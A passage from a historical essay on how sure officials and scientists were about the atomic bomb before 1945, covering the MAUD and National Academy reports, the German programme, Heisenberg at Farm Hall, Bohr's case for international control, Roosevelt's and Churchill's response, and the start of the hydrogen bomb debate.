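### The odds Lindemann gave Churchill

Churchill was cautious about the MAUD report because his scientific adviser was. The adviser, Frederick Lindemann, was an Oxford physicist who had just become Lord Cherwell, and he condensed long technical papers to about a page for Churchill. In his summary of the MAUD findings, sent on 27 August 1941, he wrote that the people working on the problem put the odds at ten to one in favour of success within two years, but that he would not bet more than two to one against, or even money.

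Odds of ten to one on mean a probability of about 91 per cent, while Lindemann's own range was 33 to 50 per cent. He still recommended going ahead, for reasons that had little to do with the odds. Ruane (2022) quotes him as writing in the same minute that whoever possessed such a weapon "would be able to dictate terms to the world". Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons* quotes another passage, in which Lindemann says it would be unforgivable to let the Germans build one first. Churchill told his chiefs of staff that he was "quite content with existing explosives" but would not stand in the way of improvement, and he approved the project within days.

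There was no bomb two years later, so Lindemann was right to discount the experts' odds, though perhaps not by enough. Ruane finds that most other government scientists thought him far too optimistic about what Britain could do alone, and by the autumn of 1942 Lindemann reluctantly agreed that only a joint project with the Americans was practicable. In August 1945 Churchill called what he had approved "a remote and speculative project".

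### Three American reports in one year

In the United States, Vannevar Bush, who organised wartime research for Roosevelt, asked the National Academy of Sciences three times in 1941 what uranium could be used for. The Academy committee's first report, in May, mentioned bombs, radioactive poisons and power stations, but was mainly about power. The second, in July, stressed the discovery of plutonium but was vague about military uses. According to Smyth, neither report suggested that uranium was likely to be decisive in the war, though both recommended more effort.

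The British findings changed this, though not at once. Bush and his colleague James Conant saw a draft of the MAUD report in July. Gosling says they went to work immediately, but Brown calls Washington's first reaction ambivalent and quotes their view that it was time to examine "whether the whole business should be continued at all". Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, the physicist who had first passed on the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He then went straight to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, who began to press for the bomb project.

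Bush now asked for a third report, specifically to check the British figures for critical mass and destructive power. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) delivered it on 6 November, a month before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The report states that a sufficient mass of uranium-235 would explode if brought together quickly, and that this was "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". All its other estimates have wide margins of error.

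The committee estimated the critical mass at 2 to 100 kilograms because nobody had measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235 (its fission cross-section). If the cross-section was 3 barns, a sphere surrounded by a thick shield to reflect neutrons back would need a radius of about 3.5 centimetres and a mass of just over 3 kilograms. If it was only 0.5 barns, the radius would be about 10.5 centimetres and the mass about 90 kilograms. The committee thought the higher cross-section more probable and noted that perhaps a hundredth of a gram of separated uranium-235 would be enough to measure it. The true value is about 1.2 barns.

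The damage was even more uncertain. In an appendix, the chemist George Kistiakowsky first assumed that a 20-kilogram bomb would do as much damage as TNT releasing the same energy, about 4,000 tons. A footnote with newer data raised this to 6,000. He then argued that such a violent shock wave would waste much of its energy as heat, perhaps enough to reduce the effect tenfold. Arthur Compton, the committee's chairman, added his own calculation that the damage would equal that of about 30 tons of TNT. The appendix's estimates for the same bomb thus differ by a factor of 200. The main report used the tenfold reduction.

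Because of this pessimism, the committee estimated that devastating Germany's military and industrial targets would take between one and ten tons of uranium-235. At the rate the American plants had reached by the end of the war, one ton would have taken nearly three years to produce, and ten tons about 27 years. The committee thought of atomic bombs as a more efficient way to do what fleets of bombers were already doing. Kistiakowsky calculated that delivering 4,000 tons of TNT by air would cost about $50 million, including lost aircraft and crews, and suggested comparing the cost of one uranium bomb with that figure.

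| | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | National Academy, November 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in a bomb | 11 kg | 2 to 100 kg | about 51 kg (in 64 kg of enriched uranium) |
| Effect | damage of 1,800 tons of TNT | energy of 300 tons per kg of uranium-235, damage of 30 tons per kg | energy of 13,000 to 15,000 tons, or 250 to 300 tons per kg |
| Separation plant | $20 million | $50 to 100 million | at least $870 million |
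| Date | material by the end of 1943 | bombs in three or four years | August 1945, after three years and nine months |

The American committee estimated the date and the mass more accurately than the British one, partly because it gave ranges. *The British Mission*, an account of Britain's part in the project, describes the American conclusions as remarkably similar to MAUD's but less optimistic about effectiveness, time and cost. The American cost estimate was still too low by a factor of nine or more. The committee also named two separation methods that seemed "definitely adequate", diffusion through barriers and the centrifuge, but the project later abandoned the centrifuge. It left out plutonium, the material used in the first bomb ever exploded. The MAUD Committee had dismissed four other methods in favour of gaseous diffusion, and three of them (plutonium, electromagnetic separation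 and thermal diffusion) helped to make the bombs of 1945.

When the report reached Roosevelt, the bomb existed almost entirely in calculations. Fermi's best stack of graphite and uranium had a multiplication factor of about 0.87, so each hundred neutrons produced only about 87 in the next generation. A chain reaction required a factor above one. Smyth writes that everyone expected purer materials to raise the factor, but nobody could be certain it would exceed one. In early December Lawrence reported that his apparatus could collect a millionth of a gram of partly purified uranium-235 in an hour. At that rate, a kilogram would have taken over 100,000 years.

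*The British Mission* says that Roosevelt ordered an all-out programme on the basis of the November report, but the spending figures suggest a slower commitment. By Ord's count, the American government spent only $15 million in the three years before September 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after. Practicability depends partly on what a government is willing to spend, and Smyth thinks that attitudes changed more than evidence in 1941. Fermi and Szilard were perhaps no more convinced than they had been the year before, but sums that would have looked enormous in 1940 had come to seem like ordinary precautions.

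### Germany reaches the opposite decision

If a bomb was clearly practicable by 1941, scientists in Germany, where fission was discovered, should have seen that too. The German army's weapons office had run a uranium project since the autumn of 1939. Its physicists knew that uranium-235 would be an explosive, and in July 1940, according to Ord, they worked out that a reactor would produce a new element that could also be used as one. In February 1942 the army's scientists estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of material, close to the American range of three months earlier.

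The army nevertheless concluded that a weapon would not arrive in time to affect the war and handed most of the research to a civilian council. In June 1942 Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer wrote in his memoirs that he asked the physicists again about dates that autumn, was told he could count on nothing for three or four years, and dropped the bomb project. Reactor research continued with modest funding.

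The National Academy had given Roosevelt the same estimate of three or four years. The Americans took it as a reason to start at once, but Germany was already fighting on several fronts and needed weapons sooner, so the Germans decided to stop. Germany also had a smaller economy than the United States, and it was within range of enemy bombers. The German judgement may well have been correct for Germany, and Blackett had said much the same about Britain.

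Ord compares a wartime government to a bidder in an auction where everyone pays but only the highest bids win anything. Nobody knew how many factories a bomb would require, or whether it would take years or decades. A country that spent too little would lose the money and get no bomb. He therefore counts the mere fact that a bomb was feasible among the most valuable secrets of the war. The Soviet Union enlarged its own project in 1942, after its spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again as soon as it heard about Hiroshima.

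German physicists also made mistakes that slowed their progress. They measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and gave it up as a material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. That left them dependent on heavy water, which was rare and came from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. For most of the war they arranged their uranium in layers, which works less well than a lattice of separate lumps. They first tried a lattice in February 1945 and came close to a chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

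### What Heisenberg knew

The best evidence of how well German physicists understood the bomb comes from Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. The British held ten German scientists there from July 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima on the evening of 6 August, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. Otto Hahn pressed him on how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Heisenberg answered, "quite honestly I have never worked it out", and explained that he had never believed anyone could obtain the pure isotope.

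He then tried to work it out aloud:

1. To split roughly the number of nuclei in a kilogram or so of uranium, one neutron has to become about 10²⁴ neutrons, which takes around 80 doublings.
2. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions and sets off in a random direction after each one. After 80 such steps it will typically be √80 × 6, or about 54 centimetres, from where it began.
3. The sphere should therefore have a radius of about 54 centimetres. Heisenberg gave the weight as about a ton, though a sphere of uranium that size would weigh more than twelve.

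The mistake is in the third step, where Heisenberg required the sphere to be large enough to hold a whole chain of 80 generations. A bomb can work even if many of its neutrons escape, and the condition Frisch and Peierls used gives a much smaller sphere. Hahn was puzzled, since he remembered Heisenberg telling him during the war that 50 kilograms would be enough. A week later, on 14 August, Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture with the correct kind of calculation and a critical radius of the right order of magnitude.

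Historians still disagree about how to interpret this. Some have argued that Heisenberg knew the answer during the war and kept it from his government. But he had no obvious reason to produce a bad calculation in front of colleagues three months after Germany had surrendered, when he did not know he was being overheard. The simplest reading is that he had picked up or guessed reasonable figures at various times without deriving one. Ord says the evidence suggests the German programme never considered a bomb using fast neutrons. That is hard to reconcile with the army's estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms, and with Heisenberg's statement at Farm Hall that he had always known uranium-235 would work with fast neutrons.

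He had not done the calculation that Frisch and Peierls did in early 1940. He thought separation was hopeless, so he saw no point in finding out how much uranium-235 a bomb required, even though whether separation was hopeless depended on that amount. Most physicists had reasoned in the same circular way in 1939, including Bohr, who said that the job would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. The project actually took about 0.4 per cent of American output in its peak year.

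### What could still go wrong in 1944

By the summer of 1944 the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, and most of its money had gone into two routes to a bomb, both of which were in trouble in July.

The plutonium route had looked safer because it avoided isotope separation. Los Alamos physicists planned to use a gun and had based its design on tiny samples of plutonium made in a cyclotron, a particle accelerator. In the spring of 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor arrived, and Emilio Segrè's group found that its nuclei split spontaneously far more often than those in the earlier samples. Some of the plutonium-239 had been in the reactor long enough to absorb a second neutron and become plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously and releases stray neutrons. The two isotopes are practically impossible to separate, so any plutonium gun would be too slow.

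Oppenheimer abandoned the plutonium gun in mid-July, about two weeks after the date on Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt. By then the government was well into building the plutonium factory at Hanford in Washington State, which took about a fifth of the project's budget. Its plutonium could now be used only in an implosion bomb, a design that a small group at Los Alamos had been studying since 1943. The laboratory had to shape the explosive charges to press evenly on all sides and devise a small neutron source at the centre to start the reaction at the right instant. Ord doubts that it would have succeeded in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and Kistiakowsky. He also suggests that the planners might have given up on plutonium if they had foreseen the problem with plutonium-240 at the start.

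Hanford's first full-sized reactor started up in late September 1944 and unexpectedly lost power within a day. A form of xenon produced by fission was absorbing the neutrons that the chain reaction needed. The reactor recovered only because the engineers had built in several hundred more channels for uranium than the physicists had asked for.

There was never much doubt that the uranium gun would work, and Los Alamos did not think it necessary to test one before use. The difficulty was producing the enriched uranium for it. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee had to shut down in late 1943 because its magnets were short-circuiting. The gaseous diffusion plant nearby was built before anyone had a satisfactory barrier for it, a component that the MAUD Committee had expected to be straightforward. Late in the war the project's managers realised that each method worked best at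 a different level of enrichment, and they ran the plants in series. In June 1944 they ordered a third type of plant, based on thermal diffusion, which could never have produced bomb material alone but could give the uranium its first slight enrichment.

For a while, the project had a workable bomb design for uranium-235 but could hardly produce the material. It was about to produce plutonium in quantity, but had no workable design for a plutonium bomb. Worse luck with implosion or with the barriers used to enrich uranium could have delayed both bombs until after the war ended.

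Yet by the end of 1944 the project's leaders could predict the date very well. On 30 December General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wrote to the army's chief of staff that the first uranium bomb should be ready about 1 August 1945, and it was ready at almost exactly that time. Ord points out that the uranium and plutonium bombs fell on Japan within three days of each other after three years of largely separate work, which he attributes to accurate scheduling as well as coincidence. Groves could also spend more to catch up whenever part of the project fell behind, which made his forecasts easier to meet.

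### Guesses before the first test

Nobody could predict the force of the plutonium bomb with similar accuracy. In the same letter Groves expected about 10,000 tons of TNT from the uranium bomb but only about 500 tons from the first implosion bombs. In July 1945 the scientists at the test site in New Mexico held a betting pool on the force of the explosion. Norman Ramsey chose zero, a complete failure. Oppenheimer chose 300 tons, Kistiakowsky 1,400, Teller 45,000 and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, 8,000. I. I. Rabi, who arrived late when few other numbers were left, won with 18,000.

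Current estimates of the yield range from about 21,000 to 25,000 tons. Churchill Archive says that the explosion exceeded all expectations, and it did exceed every figure in that list except Teller's. The pool is weak evidence of what people believed, since some of them may have picked a number for fun or to avoid numbers close to other people's. But Groves's letter was a serious planning document, and its estimate was too low by a factor of more than 40. The estimates varied widely because the yield depends on how much of the metal splits before the bomb blows itself apart. That depended on how evenly a new kind of explosive assembly would squeeze the metal, which only a full test could show.

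### How sure informed people were

The table summarizes opinion among people who knew about the work, in Britain in 1940 and in Britain and the United States after that. The 1945 column covers the days just before the first test on 16 July.

| Question | 1940 | 1941 | 1944 | July 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it possible in principle? | Frisch and Peierls were fairly confident; most physicists had not seen their argument | Almost certain, though nobody had achieved a chain reaction | No serious doubt after Fermi's reactor of 1942 | No serious doubt |
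| Is it practicable? | A guess, with no reliable figure for the cost | Yes, according to the MAUD Committee; Lindemann gave it between a third and a half within two years | Likely for uranium if the plants could deliver; in real doubt for plutonium from July | Nearly certain for uranium; implosion might still fail |
| When will it come? | No date, only a warning that separation would take months at best | End of 1943 (MAUD), or late 1944 to late 1945 (National Academy of Sciences) | Uncertain in the summer; about 1 August 1945 by December | Within weeks |
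| What will it do? | The force of about 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough to wreck a city centre | Damage of 1,800 tons of TNT (MAUD), or anything from 30 to 6,000 tons in one American appendix | About 10,000 tons for uranium and 500 for the first implosion bombs | Bets from zero to 45,000 tons; no agreement on how states would react |
| Can rivals follow? | Germany might already be building one | The idea would occur to "any capable physicist" (MAUD) | German progress unknown until late in the year; Bush and Conant gave any capable country three or four years to catch up | Germany had no bomb; guesses for the Soviet Union ran from a few years to twenty |

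## What Bohr's 1944 argument assumed

For more than four years, Bohr believed that nobody would build an atomic bomb during the war. He changed his mind in October 1943, and by early 1944 he was arguing for international control. The objection from certainty assumes that he could not have made this argument without what he learned that autumn. Testing that assumption means separating what persuaded Bohr to act from what his argument required.

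### Bohr's forecasts, 1939 to 1943

Bohr's doubt that a bomb could be built came from his own discovery. At breakfast in Princeton on 5 February 1939, the physicist George Placzek told him that his picture of fission had to be wrong. Uranium captures neutrons unusually often when they have an energy of about 25 electron volts. If capture and fission began in the same way, fission should also become more frequent at that energy, but nobody had seen this. Bohr soon realized that uranium-238 captured those neutrons, while the rare uranium-235 underwent fission. According to an essay in the journal Inference, he was relieved because he concluded that nobody could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

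On 16 April Bohr discussed the question again with Placzek and several other physicists. According to Badash and colleagues, he told them that a bomb "would take the entire efforts of a country". His remarks in Washington two weeks later confirmed that he thought a bomb was possible in principle but not in practice.

The *Inference* essay says that Bohr was right about the resources required, which is generous. The Manhattan Project needed the backing of a large country, but it used only a small fraction of that country's output, and Bohr wrote in 1944 that the work had proved much smaller than people might have expected.

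Aaserud, in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, reports that Bohr expressed the same view in lectures just before Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940, and still held it when Heisenberg visited him in September 1941. By Bohr's account, Heisenberg told him that atomic weapons would decide the war if Germany did not win it first. Heisenberg later claimed that Bohr had been shocked to learn that such weapons were feasible. *New letters expose war-time secrets* (Durrani, 2002) describes replies that Bohr drafted but never sent, in which he says he fell silent because he had not realised that Germany was working on a bomb. Aaserud, who directed the Niels Bohr Archive, warned that Bohr wrote these drafts at least sixteen years after the meeting. If the drafts are accurate, Bohr heard a leading German physicist predict atomic weapons and still did not expect any during the war.

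Early in 1943 the British secretly invited Bohr to join their scientific work, and he refused. Aaserud writes that Bohr refused because he did not believe an atomic bomb would be built soon. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr also felt responsible for his institute and for the refugees it had sheltered. But if Bohr had expected an atomic bomb to decide the war, he would have had a strong reason to go.

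James Chadwick, who wrote to encourage Bohr to come, had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier. In a 1969 interview quoted by Today in Science History, Chadwick recalled realising in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "inevitable". Bohr understood nuclear physics at least as well as Chadwick, but Chadwick also knew the Frisch–Peierls calculation and the MAUD Committee's work on isotope separation. Bohr was still thinking about the problem as it had stood in 1939. According to a letter to The New York Review of Books, he also did not know about plutonium when he left Denmark.

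When Chadwick and others told him about the American plants in October 1943, Bohr changed his mind at once. Aaserud writes that Bohr now thought a bomb might be ready within months, although the first test was 21 months away. Oppenheimer, in the shortened version of his lectures published in The New York Review of Books, compared the effect of the news on Bohr to that of Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus.

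Bohr had gone from too much pessimism to a little too much optimism. At Los Alamos, when the designers argued about how to make the small neutron source for the implosion bomb, he told them there were no difficulties in principle and they could not make it wrong. Oppenheimer said in the lecture edited by Meade that it would have been very easy to make wrong.

### The argument in five premises

After spending the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos, Bohr sent an early version of his case to Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British side of the project. He wrote to Churchill on 22 May, dated his memorandum to Roosevelt 3 July, and added a supplementary memorandum on 24 March 1945. He published the main passages in 1950 without the scientific survey he had given Roosevelt. Together, these papers contain an argument with five premises, each of which depends on some of the five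 questions about what a person can foresee. The question of effect covers both the size of the explosion and how states will respond to it.

| Premise | Questions it depends on | How firm an answer it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon of unparalleled power is on its way | Possibility, practicability and effect | Likely enough to justify talks; the date can remain open |
| The American and British lead is temporary | Whether rivals can follow | Likely that at least one rival can, within years or decades |
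| Ordinary controls will not prevent an arms race | Practicability, and whether rivals can follow | Firm about what kind of factory a bomb requires |
| An approach before the bomb is ready will build trust | Date and effect (how states will respond) | Certain only that the bomb is unfinished; a fair chance that the Soviet government would co-operate |
| An approach made later will look like coercion | Date and effect (how states will respond) | Likely that waiting would make agreement harder |

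Bohr concluded that the United States and Britain should approach the Soviet government while the bomb was still unfinished.

### The weapon

Bohr presented the weapon to both Roosevelt and Churchill as a fact, without giving odds. He wrote to Roosevelt that it "is being created" and would completely change the conditions of warfare, and he had told Churchill in May that it would "soon become available".

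Bohr's argument did not need this much confidence. He warned that, without an agreement, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. If the menace was that serious, a moderate chance of it could justify starting talks. How large the chance had to be depended on how much harm the talks would do, and Roosevelt and Churchill thought the loss of secrecy would be a serious harm.

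The argument depended more on the size of the explosion. In 1941 Arthur Compton had calculated that a bomb might do only as much damage as 30 tons of TNT. A weapon like that would not have changed the conditions of warfare, and no government would have opened its factories to foreigners to get rid of it. This is why Bohr's first serious question at Los Alamos was whether the bomb would be big enough. Twenty years later Oppenheimer said he did not know whether it had been big enough at the time, only that it "did finally get to be".

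### The lead

Bohr gave two reasons for thinking that the lead would not last. Physicists everywhere already knew the principles, and he had learned that the project had needed much less effort than expected and that researchers kept finding easier ways to produce the materials. By March 1945 he thought that any nation with great industrial resources might soon be able to make such weapons.

This premise depended more than any other on Bohr having seen the project. If building a bomb had taken a country's entire effort, few countries could have competed, and the first to build one might have kept its lead for a long time. The discovery that it took much less made a bomb feasible for both the United States and the Soviet Union.

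Bohr had almost no direct evidence about Soviet work on a bomb. In the spring of 1944 he received a letter in London from Peter Kapitza, a Soviet physicist he knew well, inviting him to the Soviet Union. Bohr and the British secret service agreed that this might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project, and together wrote a friendly refusal. The letter suggested that Soviet physicists were interested in a bomb, but it gave no indication of how far they had got.

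Others who knew the project also expected the lead to be temporary. In August 1945, Chadwick said that any nation with reasonable industry and the right materials could build a bomb within five years without American or British help, according to the newspaper report *Knowledge of Bomb Can Be Acquired in Five Years* (Papers Past). The Soviet Union took four years, with help from spies. Oppenheimer thought Bohr had somewhat overestimated how much easier the work would become by the 1950s and 1960s.

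Bohr's premise that the lead was temporary could survive a large error about dates, since it would hold whether the lead lasted four years or twenty. But a longer lead would have made an approach to the Soviet Union less urgent, leaving more time to negotiate after the war.

### The controls

Bohr told Roosevelt that "no kind of customary measures" would prevent an arms race, so he asked for mutual openness, which would have to extend to military preparations. In March 1945 he added that every major technical enterprise would have to be open to international control.

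Inspectors can only do this work if they know what to look for. Bohr believed they would, because producing uranium-235 or plutonium takes a special kind of industrial effort. Nobody could have said this with confidence in 1939, because it wasn't yet known which production methods would work. This part of his argument therefore relied on facts from a project already well advanced.

Bohr did not claim to know everything about future methods. His March memorandum proposed a standing committee of experts to follow new scientific and technical developments and recommend changes to the controls. Governments could therefore start negotiating before they knew exactly what they would have to inspect, and correct the rules later.

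This premise is in tension with the one about the lead. Bohr expected production to become simpler, which would help rivals catch up but might also help them hide their plants. He wrote that the special character of the work would make control easier "irrespective of technical refinements", but in the passages he published he gave no reason to think this would remain true as the methods improved.

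### The timing

In July 1944 Bohr warned Roosevelt that the Allies might lose a unique opportunity if they waited until the weapon was finished. The following March he explained that if they did wait, and especially if rival efforts were well advanced by then, their approach might look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept.

Bohr thought that governments could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what each was willing to give up. If the United States offered to give up the bomb before it existed, it would be making a real concession to an ally, but once it had the bomb, the same offer would carry a threat, whatever its leaders intended.

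For this premise, Bohr had to know that the bomb was unfinished, but not whether it would take six months or two years to finish. An approach could also come too early. Both sides had to find the prospect of a bomb credible, because a government that did not would have no reason to make large concessions.

Knowledge of physics could not answer the harder question of how Stalin would respond. Bohr acknowledged that only statesmen could judge what was politically possible. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr knew openness would be very hard for the Soviet Union but hoped an early offer might change the whole character of Soviet policy. Oppenheimer knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope". But he pointed out that Bohr wanted to change the situation in which Stalin would decide, so Stalin's earlier behaviour did not settle how he would respond.

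The United States tried only the late approach. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, after the first test, President Harry Truman casually told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. The United States did not raise international control with the Soviet Union until the end of that year, and the United Nations negotiations that followed failed. Their failure is weak evidence that an earlier approach would have worked. Bohr had predicted something like it, but anyone who thought Stalin would refuse at any time would have predicted it too.

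### Did Bohr need to be certain?

The timing of Bohr's campaign is the best evidence that certainty mattered to him. In the spring of 1939 he was in the United States, famous and free to speak, and he already thought an atomic explosion was possible in theory, but he did not ask any government to negotiate about it. He began to do so only after he learned that the Americans were building the factories.

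Bohr also lived under German occupation from April 1940 until his escape. He did not know that the Allies had a bomb project, so he had neither a proposal nor a statesman to take it to. In *Niels Bohr's Political Crusade during World War II*, Aaserud describes Bohr's idea of an open world as maturing during his exile.

Bohr supported a smaller precaution in 1939. Leo Szilard was asking physicists to hold back papers on the neutrons released in fission, so that German scientists could not use them. Badash and colleagues list Bohr among those who agreed, although the plan collapsed when a team in Paris published anyway. Bohr was thus willing to accept a delay in publishing when he thought a bomb impracticable, and he asked governments to reorganise their relations once he thought it practicable. This is consistent with matching the size of the precaution to the size of the risk. It does not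 show what he would have done if he had put the chance of a bomb at one in two, because he went from thinking it very unlikely to thinking it almost certain within a few days.

Bohr's letter to Churchill also supports the view that certainty mattered, and it comes close to what the objection from certainty attributes to him. He contrasted the alchemists, who had groped in the dark for a way to make gold, with modern physicists, who were working from "firmly established knowledge". But he was describing how to produce new materials "atom by atom", which physicists could already do, and not promising that a bomb made from them would explode.

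Some of the knowledge was also very new. Oppenheimer said that physicists established only in 1943 and 1944 that fast fission releases enough neutrons, quickly enough, for an explosion. Bohr was also more confident than the engineering justified, since Los Alamos had to abandon its plutonium gun two weeks after the date on his July memorandum.

Bohr's argument did not depend on when the bomb would be ready. In the July memorandum, he wrote that the situation required urgent attention "quite apart from the question of how soon the weapon will be ready", and he also set aside the part it might play in the war. This does not show that he was unsure whether the weapon would work, because he still assumed that it would be ready at some point.

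In March 1945 he went further and put the matter as a hypothetical, suggesting that the first talks need only ask what each ally's attitude would be "if the prospects opened up by the progress of physical science" came true on a large enough scale. By then the project's leaders knew roughly when the bombs would be ready, so Bohr was probably being tactful, since a hypothetical question would let the Allies raise the subject without revealing how far they had got.

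Governments could have been asked to accept inspection before anyone was certain that atomic weapons were possible. A government can promise to accept inspection if the weapons become possible, and it gives up little if they never do. Both sides only need to believe that the prospect is serious enough to discuss. The British government could have put this question to its allies in 1941, when its own advisers disagreed about whether a bomb was more likely than not.

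Bohr did not always describe his proposal so cautiously. In 1948 he wrote that the wartime aim had been to make all the partners aware of "the actual situation", and Aaserud says that Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. The Allies could make that disclosure only if they had a project, but the project did not have to have succeeded. In Oppenheimer's account, Bohr wanted a public explanation only after the governments had reached an understanding, and only "if there were in fact such a thing as an atomic bomb". Oppenheimer gave this account twenty years later, so it carries less weight than the memoranda.

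The objection from certainty is therefore right that Bohr was sure a bomb was practicable, and that learning this led him to act. But his argument would also have worked if there had been only a good chance of a bomb, provided that little would be lost by holding the first talks. Its weakest point was its reliance on a favorable Soviet response, which he hoped for but had very little evidence to expect.

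### How Roosevelt and Churchill responded

Bohr reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to the president. Early in 1944, Frankfurter reported that Roosevelt was impressed and wanted to discuss the matter with Churchill. Bohr passed this on in his May letter, writing that the president saw "grave dangers, but also unique opportunities" in the project. Both men who relayed the message hoped it was true, so it is uncertain how much Roosevelt had committed himself to.

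Churchill received Bohr on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr's "mild, philosophical vagueness" and inarticulate whisper would keep him from getting his point across. Churchill and Frederick Lindemann, now Lord Cherwell, began to bicker, and Bohr could hardly speak. Oppenheimer knew of no reply to the letter Bohr sent afterwards.

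The meeting with Roosevelt on 26 August went much better. According to Aaserud, the president said he strongly appreciated Bohr's ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill at their coming conference in Quebec. Bohr left greatly encouraged.

Less than a month later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short record of their decisions, known as the Hyde Park aide-mémoire. They rejected the idea of telling the world about the project with a view to international control. They agreed that they might perhaps use a bomb against Japan "after mature consideration", and that their countries would go on developing atomic energy together after the war for military and commercial purposes. In the last clause, they ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

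Churchill was harsher in private. He wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Aaserud traces the suspicion mainly to Kapitza's letter, and partly to Bohr's conversations with Frankfurter, who had no formal clearance to know about the bomb. Cherwell and Anderson defended Bohr, and the authorities eventually cleared him, but he had lost access to the president.

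Few people in the American government knew what the two leaders had agreed. Roosevelt did not show the aide-mémoire to any of his advisers, according to the US Energy Department's history on OSTI. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a copy. Churchill enclosed a photograph of it in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

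Oppenheimer believed that the two leaders had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a confidential approach to Stalin. There was certainly confusion about Bohr's aims. Vannevar Bush, who met Roosevelt and Cherwell three days after the aide-mémoire, had the impression that Bohr favoured immediate disclosure, the use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace maintained by Britain and America alone (*Bush's Memo of Conference*, 1944). The last of these was nearly the opposite of what Bohr proposed.

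But a clearer explanation would probably not have persuaded Churchill. The British diplomat Roger Sherfield said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roger Sherfield* (1986) that Churchill opposed wider disclosure, particularly to the Russians, which was what Bohr was asking for.

### Whether either leader doubted the bomb

Roosevelt had some grounds for doubt. In June 1942 his advisers had told him to expect a bomb by early 1944. A year later Bush gave him a new date, January 1945, and warned that it might change again. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who sets out this record on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, also notes that the aide-mémoire puts the word "bomb" in quotation marks.

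Yet the two leaders wrote of what they would do "when" a bomb was available. The cautious words "might perhaps" apply to using it against Japan, not to whether it would work. The leaders also planned to warn Japan that the bombardment would be repeated, and to continue their collaboration after the war. If they had expected the project to fail, they would have had little reason to fear a leak to the Russians.

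Roosevelt's next actions also suggest that he expected a bomb. At the September meeting that Bush recorded, he favoured a complete exchange of atomic information with Britain after the war, apparently on the basis that the two countries would use the results jointly or not at all. Bush noted Roosevelt's worries about Bohr's discretion and about how Frankfurter had found out, but no worry that the weapon might not work. General Groves later recalled that in December Roosevelt asked whether a bomb could be ready for use against Germany.

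Churchill had doubted the scientists' odds in 1941, but he had long taken atomic weapons seriously. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* traces his interest to an article of 1927, and in 1937 he told millions of newspaper readers that nuclear energy might soon be harnessed. In August 1943 he and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec that neither country would use the bomb against third parties, or give them information about it, without the other's consent. In 1944 Bohr was asking him to loosen this recently negotiated monopoly.

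The surviving evidence gives no sign that Roosevelt or Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal because he thought the bomb might fail. It suggests that they wanted secrecy, distrusted the Soviet Union and wished to keep the weapon in American and British hands. We can't rule out private doubts, since Roosevelt kept no minutes of the Hyde Park conversations, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and Wellerstein stresses how little Roosevelt wrote down about the bomb at any time.

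More certainty about the bomb might have made Bohr's task harder, because a leader who was surer that it would work had more reason to keep it from others. When Bohr told Churchill that the bomb would have "devastating power far beyond any previous possibilities", he also gave him a reason not to share it.

Bush was as confident of the bomb as either leader, but he disagreed with their policy. He thought that a close arrangement with Britain that ignored the rest of the world might badly damage relations with the Soviet Union. He also expected open publication and rapid progress in many countries after the war. In the Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush wrote that he had told Stimson he was "appalled" because the president seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through". Bush and James Conant had just given Stimson a memorandum of their own.

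## The hydrogen bomb: arguing for control before anyone knew how to build it

In a memorandum to Stimson dated 30 September 1944, Bush and Conant argued that the United States and Britain could not keep atomic weapons to themselves. Part of their case concerned the hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build. American scientists and officials debated for more than six years whether to build, control or renounce it before anyone found a working design. The hydrogen bomb therefore tests the objection from certainty better than Bohr's case does, because the people who urged restraint could not have known that anyone would manage to build it.

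### Fusion and the first design

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. The main fuel in the early plans was deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. According to *Hydrogen Bomb and International Control*, a paper printed for the US Congress, two deuterium nuclei fuse to produce either helium and a neutron or a proton and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. Both reactions release energy.

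Nuclei repel each other, so deuterium fuses only at hundreds of millions of degrees. In early 1942 Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller discussed over lunch whether a fission bomb could supply the heat. If it could, the explosion would have no natural limit, because deuterium has no critical mass and a designer could keep adding more of it. Deuterium also cost only cents per gram, while fission explosives cost hundreds of dollars per gram.

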